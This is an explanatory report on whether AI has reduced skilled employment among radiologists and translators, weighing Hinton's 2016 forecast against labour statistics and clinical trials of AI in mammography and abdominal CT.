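# Radiologists and translators as early tests of AI's effect on skilled employment

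## The two occupations and what was predicted for them

Radiologists are doctors who interpret medical images such as X-rays and CT scans, and translators turn written text from one language into another. Both occupations often come up in arguments about whether artificial intelligence (AI) will replace skilled workers, because software could do a good part of each job years before it could do much other professional work. For radiologists, the argument goes back to a remark by the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI and later a Nobel laureate. He said "People should stop training radiologists now" on 27 October 2016, during a panel at a Toronto conference organised by Creative Destruction Lab, a programme for start-ups.

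The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the room, has posted the video of the moment, and MRIquestions' *Is the Singularity Near*, a page on a teaching site about medical imaging, has the fullest transcript. Hinton compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff and not yet looked down. He called it "just completely obvious" that within five years deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks on large sets of examples) would "do better than radiologists", because it would get far more experience. He then loosened the deadline, saying "It might be ten years but we've got plenty of radiologists already." The ten years ended on 27 October 2026. He added that he had said this at a hospital, where it was badly received. He seems to have said it often. Mukherjee's *AI versus MD* (2017) quotes almost the same words from an interview, and Synced's *Yoshua Bengio,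 Geoffrey Hinton, Richard Sutton and Ruslan Salakhutdinov Panel Summary* (2017), written by an attendee, describes it as a joke Hinton often made to students about jobs that would be gone in five years.

The five-year claim is about performance, and only the advice is about employment. The advice follows from the claim if reading images is most of what hospitals pay radiologists for. Gans draws a similar distinction and thinks only the performance claim lay within Hinton's expertise. Still, the advice was defensible on Hinton's own premises. A radiology resident writing in The New Republic in 2024 described the American route after college as four years of medical school, a preliminary year, four years of residency and one or two of fellowship. Someone who began in the autumn of 2016 would have finished in 2026 or 2027, about when the ten years were up. The resident knew at least a few people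 who had chosen other careers because of such predictions.

Hinton has since revised the prediction more than once. In 2023, according to the same resident, he gave deep learning another 10 or 15 years to match radiologists. Lohr's *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon* (2025) reports that he told the New York Times by email that he had spoken too broadly. He wrote that he had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. In June 2026 he explained further in Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026). He said demand for scans is elastic, so doctors order more of them when reading gets cheaper and faster. He said he had also misjudged the job because he based his idea of a radiologist on a former student who only interpreted scans and "never talked to people". Hinton still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually,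 but he said he did not know for sure whether there would then be fewer radiologists than today.

The 2026 account is more convincing. A forecast about image analysis alone would not have justified telling people to stop training as radiologists. Hinton gave that advice because he assumed image analysis was the whole job.

Andrew Ng, another leading machine-learning researcher, also warned of a threat to radiologists in 2016. He told The Economist that a specialised radiologist might be in more danger from machines than an executive assistant. Applied Radiology's *Rest assured, you are safe from artificial intelligence* quoted his remark while trying to calm its readers. Radiologists also argued about the threat among themselves. RSNA's *Not So Elementary* (2016) reports on a debate at the annual meeting of the Radiological Society of North America, where Dr. Siegel, a radiologist, called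 it silly to expect replacement within 20 years because a scan holds far more complex information than a photograph of a dog or a cat.

Economists replied later that year. In *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2016) argued that AI lowers the cost of prediction, which they define as using known information to generate new information, and leaves people to judge what to do with it. If software estimates a one-in-three chance that a liver mass is malignant, somebody still has to decide whether to operate. They thought one radiologist might do the work of many, but called it a "very thin characterization" of the job to assume that machines would take over all of it. They also left open whether radiologists or other specialists would make the remaining judgments. Their forecast was more careful than Hinton's and harder to prove wrong, since it is consistent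 with either a steep fall in the number of radiologists or no fall at all.

### From the request to the signed report

A diagnostic radiologist's work starts before any images are taken. The doctor treating the patient orders a scan to answer a clinical question, and a radiologist chooses the protocol, which is how the images should be taken to answer it. A technologist then runs the scanner. According to *Workflow Challenges of Enterprise Imaging*, the department's information system turns the order into an entry on the scanner's worklist, the technologist checks the patient's details against it, and the finished images go to a digital archive, which builds a worklist for each radiologist by specialism.

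*Artificial Intelligence for the Future Radiology Diagnostic Service* (Mun, Wong and colleagues, 2021) describes how the radiologist reads the images, compares them with the patient's earlier scans to see whether things have got better or worse, and dictates the findings into speech-recognition software. There is more to read than there used to be, as the average CT exam grew from 82 images in 1999 to 679 in 2010. The signed report then goes to the doctor who requested the exam. The Canadian Association of Radiologists' standard *Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings* (2025) makes this final report the definitive means of communicating the result. The work often ends there, but sometimes the two doctors then discuss the case.

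Estimates of how much of a radiologist's day goes to reading images vary widely. Langlotz (2025), in *The Effect of AI on the Radiologist Workforce*, averaged two observational studies and found that radiologists spent 67% of their time performing and interpreting imaging studies, 5.5% choosing protocols, and about 11% talking to technologists, nurses, other radiologists and the treating doctors. Gans estimates that diagnosis takes only about a third. Part of the gap may come from different definitions, because Langlotz's largest category includes procedures and report writing. His evidence is also thin, since one of the two studies followed 14 radiologists at three Canadian hospitals and the other followed a single neuroradiology trainee.

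In Langlotz's figures, radiologists spent 0.2% of their time talking to patients, or about a minute in a ten-hour day. Bedside conversation is therefore unlikely to protect the jobs of the diagnostic radiologists Hinton had in mind, although defenders of the occupation often appeal to the human touch. *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes one who says that a computer cannot hold a crying patient's hand, but she is an interventional radiologist, a doctor who carries out procedures under image guidance.

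Commentators sometimes blur the distinction between radiologists, the doctors who read medical images, and technologists, who take them. Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, moves from Hinton's prediction to a shortage of technologists around San Francisco. That shortage isn't evidence for or against demand for radiologists.

### Translators and interpreters

Translators work with written language, and interpreters with speech or sign. Some people do both, but the skills are different. A conference interpreter interprets while the speaker is still talking and has no chance to revise. Translators usually translate into their native language. They work on texts such as user manuals, patients' records and novels, and may revise a text several times.

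Translators have long used software, and according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Interpreters and Translators*, nearly all of them use it. A translation memory stores previously translated sentences and suggests them when similar ones appear. Machine translation software drafts the whole text in the other language, and the translator then corrects the draft, which the trade calls post-editing.

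The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counts translators and interpreters under a single occupational code, with 73,900 jobs in 2025. This makes the effect of AI harder to detect, because growth in work such as sign-language interpreting over video, where the Bureau expects demand to rise, could hide a fall in written translation.

No forecast about translators became as famous as Hinton's. The Bureau projects slightly slower growth through 2035 for the combined occupation than for all occupations, and reasons that computers cannot yet match human translators in most cases. But a client may well accept a worse translation for a much lower price.

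### Why these two jobs became test cases

Machine translation reached the public first. Google released its Translate app in 2010, so free translation had been available on phones for six years when Hinton spoke. In the autumn of 2016, Google began moving the service to neural translation, which uses a neural network to translate each sentence as a whole rather than phrase by phrase. Large language models, which can translate as well as do many other tasks, reached a mass public with ChatGPT in late 2022.

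The turning point for AI's work with images came in 2012, when Hinton and his students soundly beat the best computer-vision methods of the day. Hinton tells the story to Mitchell in *Machine Learning*, a podcast on the history of the field. Radiologists had encountered cruder software well before then. American regulators approved the first program for marking suspicious areas on mammograms in 1998, Mun and colleagues note, and Agrawal and colleagues trace the profession's worry about machines back to 1960.

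Both jobs suited the technology. Translators already received and delivered their work as computer files. Radiology departments began giving up film in the late 1990s, and in GRASP Lab's *This job has become the ultimate case study* (2026), a repost of a CNN report, a Cleveland Clinic radiologist says that nearly every American X-ray, CT and MRI is now available digitally. Developers could train programs on these files and check the results by comparing a program's reading with a later biopsy, or its translation with a professional's. These checks are imperfect, since many findings never lead to a biopsy and most sentences have more than one good translation, but they are far easier than marking a legal strategy or a school lesson. Mousa, in *The algorithm will see you now, Out Loud*, gives much the same reasons for radiology, citing digital images, clear benchmarks and repeatable tasks.

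These are reasons a program might do well on a task, but they leave out the rest of the job. John Mongan, a radiologist and AI specialist in San Francisco, says in The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Premature Autopsy* that the forecasters understood computer vision but did not really understand radiology.

In 2016 people cited radiologists to show that AI would take professional jobs. In January 2026 technology executives at the World Economic Forum in Davos and a White House paper on AI and the economy were citing them as a hopeful case.

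### Exposure, displacement and the counterfactual

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing three ideas that economists keep apart. Exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up. Displacement happens when people lose paid work because a machine does it instead. The counterfactual is what would have happened without the technology, which researchers have to estimate because nobody can observe it.

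Suppose a hospital employs 12 radiologists who each report 40 scans a day, or 480 in total. It buys software that helps with six of their ten tasks, so their exposure is 60%. Each radiologist can now report 60 scans a day. If the hospital still needs 480 scans a day, eight radiologists are enough and the software has displaced four. If demand rises to 720, all 12 keep their jobs, and the number employed stays the same even though each radiologist reports more scans.

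The hospital still employs 12 radiologists, but whether the software reduced employment depends on why the number of scans rose from 480 to 720. If an ageing population would have needed 720 scans anyway, the hospital would have needed 18 radiologists without the software, so it has six fewer posts than it would have had. If doctors ordered the extra scans only because reports came back faster, the hospital would have stayed at 480 scans and 12 radiologists without the software, so nobody lost work because of it.

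Langlotz estimated, task by task, how much of radiologists' time AI might save over five years, partly from published evidence and partly from his own judgment. He arrived at 33% fewer hours, with a range from 14% to 49%. He nevertheless thinks job losses are unlikely, because he expects growth in imaging to more than absorb the saving. If the same scans need a third fewer hours, the number of scans has to rise by about half to bring total hours back to where they started. Langlotz did not model future volumes, but he points to a near doubling of cross-sectional scans such as CT and MRI over the past decade, which works out at roughly 40% in five years, somewhat less than the growth needed. He may still be right, since he regards his estimate as the upper end of what is likely and most areas are short of radiologists. But his conclusion depends on a guess about demand at least as much as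 on anything he measured about AI.

The first question about radiologists and translators is whether AI has disrupted their work, meaning that it has caused a marked fall in employment, pay or the volume of paid work compared with what would have happened without it. The second is what the presence or absence of disruption would show about other jobs.

Gans compares radiologists to a canary in a coal mine. He argues that a dead canary may have died of something other than gas, but a live one is good evidence that the air is safe, and radiologists are still doing well. This argument works only if radiologists have been exposed to AI, and Gans himself reports reasons to doubt that. Most radiology programs look for a single finding in one type of image, and a developer who retrains an approved model needs new approval. Translators have been much more exposed, since anyone with a phone can machine-translate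 a document and most fields don't restrict the work to licensed translators. If translators' work has shrunk, though, other causes have to be ruled out before the decline can be attributed to AI.

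## Deciding what would count as disruption

Headcount, usually the first measure people check when they ask whether AI has disrupted an occupation, is a poor early warning because it tends to change last. Michael Handel's *Growth trends for selected occupations considered at risk from automation* (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2022) notes that firms may cut jobs by not replacing people who leave, which slows the decline. Most statistics still count a freelance translator who has lost half her clients as a translator. Other signs should appear earlier, but the data on them are mostly worse.

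### The signs in the order they would probably appear

For translators, the price per word would probably fall first, because a client who thinks software now does most of the job can ask for a discount on the next order, long before anyone leaves the occupation. No official American series tracks this price. The evidence comes from agencies' rate lists, freelance websites and surveys by translators' associations, which people who have given up translating rarely answer. The rate can also mislead when the work changes. Suppose a translator charges 12 cents a word and translates 300 words an hour, earning $36. If she switches to post-editing at 6 cents a word and gets through 700 words an hour, her rate has halved but she earns $42 an hour. She also needs twice as many words to earn the same total as before, and the rate doesn't show whether she can find that much work.

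Prices are less informative about American radiologists. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, sets its own fees for reading scans, and private insurers often use those fees as a starting point, so a cut in fees may have nothing to do with software.

Freelance orders would fall next, since a client can stop sending work without dismissing anybody. Translation agencies have the best records of these orders but rarely publish them. The US Census Bureau uses tax records to count one-person translation and interpreting businesses and total their receipts, but the figures come out about two years late and don't separate translation from interpreting. The nearest equivalent in radiology is the scans that hospitals send to outside groups to be read, and those groups' records are also private.

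A fall in vacancies is another possible sign of disruption, because employers who expect to need fewer people can stop advertising before they dismiss anyone. Researchers often measure vacancies with online job advertisements, which the company Lightcast collects on a large scale. O*NET OnLine's *In Demand Technologies 29-1224.00*, a page on a US government occupational database, uses Lightcast postings linked to the official code for radiologists. But an employer may advertise one post several times, and clients don't usually advertise translation orders as jobs.

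Recruiters' records are another source on vacancies. Radiology Business' *Radiologists among employers' 5 most-requested specialists, staffing firm says* (2025) describes AMN Healthcare's review of 1,420 searches it carried out for clients between April 2024 and March 2025. Such records cover only one firm's clients. Employers also tend to pay a recruiter when they can't fill a post themselves, so the records show a shortage better than a surplus.

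A fall in the intake of trainees would take longer to appear. The National Resident Matching Program, which matches American medical graduates to training posts, publishes the number of radiology posts that hospitals offer and fill each year. The number filled depends on what applicants believe as well as on what hospitals need. Hinton's advice could have left training posts unfilled even if no hospital had bought any software. A change in intake also takes years to affect headcount, because a doctor who begins specialist training in 2026 will finish in 2031, or a year or two later with a fellowship. Enrolment in translation courses is an even weaker sign, because many translators never take one.

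Employees' hours would probably fall before their pay or headcount, because an employer can cut overtime without renegotiating salaries. The main official source of data on hours is the Current Population Survey, a monthly survey of American households, but it includes very few people in either occupation.

The main source for wages is Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics (OEWS), the Bureau of Labor Statistics' large survey of employers. It leaves out overtime pay and the earnings of self-employed people, and the damage to translators would start among the self-employed. Average wages can also rise because the lowest-paid people have left. Until recently, the survey gave no exact median for radiologists. For May 2023 the bureau published only that the median was at least $115 an hour, while for May 2025 it gave $202.34.

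This order is a best guess, and licensing rules or long contracts could change it. Any one sign could have an explanation other than disruption, so several appearing in roughly this order would be much more convincing. Showing that AI was responsible would still require a comparison with similar workers whom it affected less.

### Four ways of counting the same people

Headcount sounds like the simplest sign to measure, but four kinds of source give four different totals.

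OEWS counts full-time and part-time employees alike at a sample of about 1.1 million workplaces. According to the technical note in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026), OEWS excludes the self-employed and the owners and partners of unincorporated firms. Many translators are freelancers and many radiologists are partners in their practices, so OEWS misses many workers in both occupations. It can also double-count a radiologist who is on the payroll of two hospitals.

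The Bureau also publishes a base-year count with its ten-year Employment Projections. It uses OEWS to work out the mix of occupations in each industry and adds self-employed workers from the household survey. For interpreters and translators in 2025, OEWS gives 52,060 employees and the projections give 73,900 jobs. Most of the difference of nearly 22,000 should be self-employed people. Using the larger figure as "before" and the smaller as "after" would show a false 30% drop in employment.

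The household survey counts people instead of jobs and includes freelancers. But interpreters and translators hold only about one American job in 2,300, so a survey of roughly 60,000 households reaches just a few dozen of them in any month. It also counts anyone who did an hour's paid work in the survey week as employed, so a freelancer's lost orders don't show up unless researchers also look at hours.

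Professional registers avoid sampling. The American Medical Association keeps records on American doctors, including those who own their practices. Handel used these records to count 37,068 radiologists in patient care in 2019, a higher figure than in any of the four latest editions of OEWS. But retirements can be slow to appear in a register, and a doctor who halves her hours still counts as one doctor. American translators need no general licence, so they have no equivalent register.

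### A false alarm in the radiologist figures

OEWS data published in 2025 appeared to show a collapse in radiologist employment. The estimate fell 18%, from 31,960 in May 2023 to 26,290 in May 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2025).

| OEWS edition | Employed radiologists | Relative standard error |
|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | 29,250 | 6.3% |
| May 2023 | 31,960 | 5.2% |
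| May 2024 | 26,290 | not in the news release |
| May 2025 | 26,770 | not in the news release |

The relative standard error gives the likely sampling error as a percentage of the estimate. For May 2023, that error is about 1,660 radiologists, so the usual 95% range runs from about 28,700 to 35,200. The 2024 estimate falls below that range. If its error was similar and the two estimates were independent, they would be about two and a half standard errors apart, which many researchers would accept as a real change.

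But the estimates aren't independent. Each edition pools six half-yearly panels of employers collected over three years, and the 2023 and 2024 editions share four of them, so the difference between the editions comes mainly from the two new panels that replaced two old ones. If every panel counted equally, the new pair would have had to show about 17,000 fewer radiologists than the old pair to lower the average by 5,670. That is more than half of all the radiologists in the survey, and hospitals would have noticed a loss that large. The Bureau's real weighting is more complicated, but this calculation gives a rough idea of how large a true one-year fall would have to be.

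A likelier explanation is that the sample happened to include different employers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Frequently Asked Questions*, an archived page from about 2017, says that the survey samples the largest establishments only once every three years, and warns that its method "limits the usefulness of OES data for time series analysis" (OES was the survey's earlier name). About a third of sampled workplaces don't respond. The Bureau estimates figures for these, and for the workplaces it never sampled, from a handful of similar employers that did respond. In an occupation of fewer than 32,000 employees, a few large practices can noticeably change the estimate.

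Local estimates vary even more from year to year. Between May 2022 and May 2023, the estimate rose from 1,760 to 2,660 for the Boston area and fell from 1,530 to 820 for the Chicago area. Estimates for other small medical specialties also change sharply. Between May 2024 and May 2025, the estimated number of neurologists rose by 38% and the estimated number of ophthalmologists, excluding pediatric ones, fell by 26%. Neurologists take years to train, so a rise of more than a third in 12 months is as hard to believe as the disappearance of radiologists.

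Editions three years apart make a fairer comparison because they have no panels in common. Between May 2022 and May 2025, the estimate for radiologists fell by 8%. If the later estimate has about the same relative error as the earlier ones, the fall is about one standard error, which chance alone could easily produce. Average pay in the survey rose by 16% over the same three years, which would be unlikely if employers were cutting staff.

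Even a real fall in the OEWS count wouldn't necessarily mean layoffs. A radiologist who leaves a hospital's payroll to become a partner in an unincorporated practice drops out of the count without losing any work. For the same reason, the count can miss a loss of work among translators, since an agency can halve its freelance orders while keeping all its own staff, the only people OEWS would count.

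### Testing for a break in the trend

A longer run of figures makes one odd edition matter less. Handel used this approach to test a claim common in the 2010s, that robots and AI had begun to destroy jobs much faster than earlier computers had. He took his occupations from the examples in four widely cited works that made the claim: Brynjolfsson and McAfee's *The Second Machine Age*, Ford's *Rise of the Robots*, a report by the McKinsey Global Institute, and a paper by Frey and Osborne, the source of the well-known estimate that 47% of American jobs were at risk over about 20 years.

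That gave him 28 occupations. He judged that earlier computing had had little effect on 11 of them, including radiologists, translators, truck drivers and janitors, so a fall in their employment would be easier to attribute to AI. Earlier software or the internet had probably already affected the other 17, such as travel ticket agents, tax preparers and journalists.

He compared three periods, using OEWS for 1999–2009 and the fuller counts from the projections programme for 2008–18. He had to rely on the Bureau's projections for 2019–29, and he avoided the 2020–30 set because the pandemic had distorted employment in its starting year. He also checked the Bureau's old projections for 2008–18 against what had happened. If the claim was right, the named occupations should have started shrinking after 2008, or shrinking faster than before.

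Handel found no general acceleration in job loss. Radiologists needed a separate count, based on medical records. The other ten occupations in the first group grew by 10.4% in 1999–2009 and by 13.9% in 2008–18, when all American jobs grew by 6.6%. The 17 that earlier computing had affected did worse. Their growth slowed from 7.1% to 2.7%, and they were projected to shrink by 1.8% in the decade to 2029. Some of them shrank sharply. The number of telemarketers halved between 2008 and 2018, but it had already dropped by 37% in the previous decade, and the Bureau's researchers mostly blamed caller ID and "do not call" lists.

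The old projections were nearly right for the whole set of occupations, with projected growth of 7.8% and actual growth of 7.5%. But they could be badly wrong for single occupations. The Bureau expected the number of computer programmers to fall by 3% between 2008 and 2018, and it fell by 41%.

The study also helps decide how large a fall should count as marked. To lose 47% of its jobs in 20 years, an occupation must shrink by about 27% each decade. Of the 669 occupations that Handel could follow from 1999 to 2018, only 15% shrank by even 25% a decade, and they had held 9% of jobs at the start. A sustained fall of a quarter in ten years is therefore unusual enough to need an explanation. However, this standard can miss serious disruption, because an occupation that would otherwise have grown by 30% could be seriously disrupted without shrinking.

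Handel was wary of arguing from single occupations. The median American occupation had only about 54,000 jobs in 2019, or 0.03% of the total, and small occupations tend to have larger percentage swings in employment. A job title can also cover people who do quite different work, only some of whom a machine could replace. Writers sometimes get basic numbers wrong too. One credited a tax program with doing the work of hundreds of thousands of tax preparers, although the occupation had never reached 100,000 jobs in the available statistics.

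Radiologists and translators together hold less than 0.1% of American jobs, so the warning applies to them. It applies equally to people who cite the healthy market for radiologists as proof that AI is harmless. The two occupations help show how AI changes demand for skilled work, but they are far too small and unusual to represent the whole workforce.

The study's biggest limitation now is that its observed figures end in 2018 or 2019, a few years after Google began moving to neural translation but before ChatGPT appeared. Handel also starts the AI era in 2008, so the first four years of that period came before the 2012 advance in image recognition. The findings are good evidence against the more dramatic claims of the 2010s but very little evidence about large language models. And since Handel measured only numbers of jobs, he could have missed a fall in prices or freelance orders even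 in the years he covered.

### The Bureau's new exposure categories

Newer projections don't fill the gap, because the Bureau is slow to build new technology into them. In *Employment Projections* (2026), published on 27 August, the Bureau says it generally makes such adjustments conservatively, for example when there is convincing evidence of a long-term structural change. An early effect of AI could therefore begin some time before a projection reflected it. The Bureau also suggests paying more attention to the direction and relative size of a projected change than to the exact figure.

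On the same day, the Bureau of Labor Statistics released a separate measure of exposure, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*. The Bureau combined five outside studies to rate every occupation's exposure as low, moderate, high or very high.

Three of the studies are theoretical. Felten, Raj and Seamans asked people in an online survey how ten uses of AI, including image recognition, related to the abilities that jobs require. Eloundou and colleagues had human experts and the language model GPT-4 judge whether a large language model could at least halve the time a task takes. Eisfeldt and colleagues used the same approach with an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, as the judge. The other two are based on how people actually use AI. Researchers at Anthropic matched work-related use of its Claude models to the tasks of each occupation, and researchers at Microsoft did something similar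 with its Copilot assistant.

The Bureau first turned each study's scores into ranks, so that an occupation with a rank of 0.8 scored higher than 80% of the others. For each occupation, it then took the median rank from the three theoretical studies as a measure of what AI might do, and the median from the two studies of use as a measure of what people seem to use it for. A clustering algorithm, which groups similar cases, used these two medians to sort the 831 occupations into the four categories. For the 75 occupations that lacked a score from at least one study, the Bureau estimated the missing scores from the other studies and from the occupation's broad group.

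The categories are based on ranks, so no occupation would need to change category even if AI became able to do twice as much of every job. The theoretical studies also assume that AI is no more capable than it was in mid-2023. The Bureau warns that the categories don't forecast jobs or wages, or distinguish AI that replaces people from AI that helps them.

The method suits translators fairly well because they work with text and people regularly ask chatbots to translate. It still misses some exposure, since data from Claude or Copilot don't include clients' use of dedicated translation programs. The category also includes interpreters.

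Records of general chatbot use are a poor measure of AI's effect on radiologists. Most software that reads scans is specialised and connected to a hospital's own systems, so when it flags a possible bleed in the brain, nothing appears in a chatbot's records. A radiologist's request for help with the wording of a report might appear there.

The theoretical scores have a similar bias, because two of the three studies concern language models. Suppose radiologists ranked at 0.4 and 0.5 in those two studies, but at 0.9 in Felten and colleagues' study because image recognition matters so much to the job. The median would be 0.5, the higher of the two language-based ranks, and no third rank could raise it further. A radiologist's category therefore depends mainly on the writing and other text work in the job, and very little on whether a program can read a chest X-ray.

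All five studies also treat an occupation as a set of separate tasks. A program that finds a tumour in seconds may save little time if a doctor must still examine every image before signing the report. For radiologists, it is more useful to know which programs hospitals have bought, how often doctors use them, and whether any scan reports now go out without a doctor checking them.

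## Checking what AI does in radiology departments

Computer-aided detection, early software for marking mammograms, reached American hospitals almost two decades before Hinton's remark. In trials in the 1990s, radiologists who used it read mammograms more accurately than radiologists working alone. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, approved the first program in 1998, and a small extra payment from Medicare then helped the software spread. By 2010 radiologists were using it on about 74% of American mammograms, according to another article by Mousa, *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, published in Works in Progress.

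The software helped much less in ordinary clinics. Researchers studied 430,000 screening mammograms from 200,000 women at 43 community clinics in three states between 1998 and 2002. At the seven clinics that adopted the software, doctors did 20% more biopsies but found no more cancers. Other researchers compared the software with double reading, in which a second radiologist reads every image. With the software, doctors called back 10% more women and found no more cancers, while double reading led to more cancers being found with slightly fewer callbacks.

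Part of the trouble was that doctors trusted the software too much. In a 2004 experiment, 20 breast-screening specialists read mammograms with the software's marks, and a different group read the same films without them. The first group found barely half of the cancers and the second found 68%. Differences between the groups could explain some of the gap, but it was widest for tumours the software had failed to mark, so readers may have assumed that unmarked films were clean. Psychologists call this automation bias. Wu (2026), in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, still considers it a danger, especially for trainees, who haven't yet seen enough scans to know when the computer is wrong.

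The old programs relied on image features that engineers had chosen by hand, and they marked far too many harmless spots. Deep learning has improved accuracy, so the old programs' record isn't a reason to expect newer software to be as inaccurate. But automation bias could affect doctors supervising any program.

### Why accuracy falls at another hospital

CheXNet, a neural network released in 2017, seemed to confirm the first half of Hinton's prediction within about a year. Its developers trained it on more than 100,000 chest X-rays, and in their test it detected pneumonia more accurately than a panel of qualified radiologists. It was free and could classify an X-ray in under a second. But pneumonia is one of many findings a radiologist looks for on a chest X-ray, and success on one collection of images doesn't guarantee success on another.

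A neural network learns whatever patterns in its training images correlate with the diagnosis, including some that have nothing to do with disease. For example, a hospital might X-ray its sickest patients in bed with a portable machine, which leaves a slightly different grain in the image. A network trained there can score well partly by recognising the machine. At a hospital that uses portable machines for everyone, that clue is useless, so accuracy drops. Works in Progress reports that accuracy can fall by as much as 20 percentage points when researchers test a program on another hospital's data. Of the programs cleared in 2024 whose makers disclosed the number of test sites, 38% had been tested at only one hospital.

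Developers also often leave blurred pictures and cases on which experts disagree out of the training images, so the network is trained on the easy cases that doctors already get right. One radiologist described a program that labels surgical staples as bleeding because of the bright streaks they leave in the image.

A program can become less useful at a new site, even if it loses no accuracy, because the disease it detects may be rarer there. Suppose a program catches 90% of patients with a disease and wrongly flags 10% of those without it. Half of its alerts are right if one patient in ten has the disease, but only about 8% are right if one in a hundred does. A radiologist must check and dismiss the rest.

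Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026), in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, measured how much results vary between studies of newer mammography software. They pooled 14 studies covering 1.2 million examinations and measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that the software scores a random image with cancer higher than a random image without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect software would get 1. The average was 0.89, but a new screening programme could expect anything from 0.73 to 0.96. Later studies didn't report reliably higher accuracy than earlier ones. Ciurescu and colleagues therefore recommend that each programme test the software on its own images before using it.

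### The Swedish and German screening studies

The evidence for AI is also strongest in breast screening. The strongest study is MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to screening with or without AI in 2021 and 2022. In the comparison group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is normal in Sweden. In the AI group, software marked suspicious areas for the radiologists and gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two of them read it.

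Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that radiologists in the AI group found 29% more cancers with 44% less reading. That saving is in the number of readings, not hours. Radiologists made 61,248 readings with AI and 109,692 without it, or about 1.2 and 2.1 per woman, according to ScienceBlog's *AI catches more breast cancers and cuts radiologist workload by nearly half*. Nearly all of the saving came from dropping the second reader. American radiologists usually read mammograms alone, so the same method would save far less of their work.

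The trial's final results, published in January 2026, covered interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round. A rise in these would have suggested that screening missed more tumours without the second reader. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, found 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% range from 0.65 to 1.18. The top of that range was below 1.20, the highest ratio the researchers had said they would tolerate, so AI met their standard. In its announcement, the university emphasises the fall in interval cancers from 93 without AI to 82 with it, but a difference of 11 could easily be chance.

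Screening caught 80.5% of the cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the other, with the same rate of false alarms. Working back from these percentages gives about 338 cancers found with AI and 262 without. The groups were almost the same size, so screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared in the following two years. Some of the other 65 would probably have been found at a later screening, and others might never have caused harm. Two years of follow-up isn't enough to distinguish them. The trial is still good evidence that one radiologist with this software can safely replace two for most Swedish mammograms. Gommers says that it "does not support replacing healthcare professionals with AI".

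PRAIM, a German study, was much larger but not randomised. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women screened at 12 sites. The 119 radiologists chose for each examination whether to use software from Vara, a Berlin company that employed some of the researchers. The software labelled the least suspicious mammograms as normal in the radiologist's worklist. If the radiologist passed a mammogram that the software had rated highly suspicious, a "safety net" alert prompted a second look. Because the alert came only after the radiologist had decided, it avoided some of the automation bias seen in 2004.

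After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, a gain of 17.6%, and called back about as many women in both groups. The raw rates were 6.4 and 6.0, a gap less than half as large. The researchers adjusted the rates because radiologists had used the AI viewer more often for mammograms that the software labelled normal, so the AI group contained more women who were unlikely to have cancer. A placebo comparison found almost no effect, which supports the adjustment. About 0.6 of the one extra cancer per 1,000 was ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that doesn't always become dangerous. The increase in invasive cancers was small enough to be chance.

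The study also suggests what would happen if nobody read the mammograms that the software classified as normal, which made up 56.7% of all examinations. Radiologists found 45 cancers among these 262,055 examinations, or about one in 5,800. In a simulation that dropped all of these readings, the AI group's detection rate was still 16.7% higher than the comparison group's, because the safety net had added more detections than the automation lost. The simulation couldn't count tumours that both the software and the radiologists had missed.

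The time saved would be smaller than 56.7%, because normal mammograms are quicker to read. With the AI viewer, radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on an examination labelled normal and 67 seconds on any other. Examinations labelled normal made up 59% of the AI group, so skipping them would save about 46% of that group's reading time. Eisemann and colleagues couldn't measure reading times without AI, so PRAIM doesn't show whether the software made radiologists faster.

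Ciurescu and colleagues give the randomised evidence more weight than studies such as PRAIM, and conclude that AI is ready to be a second reader or to sort cases, but not to replace the radiologist. They searched for work published up to the end of 2025, so they missed MASAI's interval-cancer results, which strengthen the argument for using AI to sort cases. However, screening mammograms are unusually uniform. Radiographers take the same few views of each woman to answer one question, and the answer is nearly always no. Results from screening therefore don't carry over easily to a CT scan of someone with unexplained abdominal pain.

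### Tests on wider kinds of cases

Abdominal CT is a harder test because each scan holds hundreds of images of crowded organs, any of which could be diseased. In September 2026, researchers from the Chinese company Alibaba and a hospital of Zhejiang University published a model for these scans in the journal Science. According to their own summary of *RADAR*, they trained it on more than 400,000 scans by matching images of each organ with the sentences about it in doctors' reports, so doctors did not have to mark the images by hand. The model recognises 146 findings in 18 organs and other structures, which weakens the old objection that each program looks for only one thing.

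The researchers compared the model with 26 radiologists from 14 institutions on scans of 300 patients. 澎湃新闻's *首个专家级通用医疗影像AI登上《科学》* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that the model's average performance beat 23 of them, and three senior radiologists did slightly better. 新智元's *Hinton错了！中国AI登顶Science，全球首个专家级通用影像AI来了* (2026) gives an average AUC of 0.913 on 39,160 examinations at the developers' own site and about 0.895 at eight outside centres. The outside centres covered between 68 and 136 of the findings, so the two averages aren't strictly comparable, but there is no sign of a large drop in accuracy. This is probably the best evidence so far that AI can do a large part of the reading for a difficult type of scan. In practice, a radiologist would also know the patient's symptoms, history and laboratory results.

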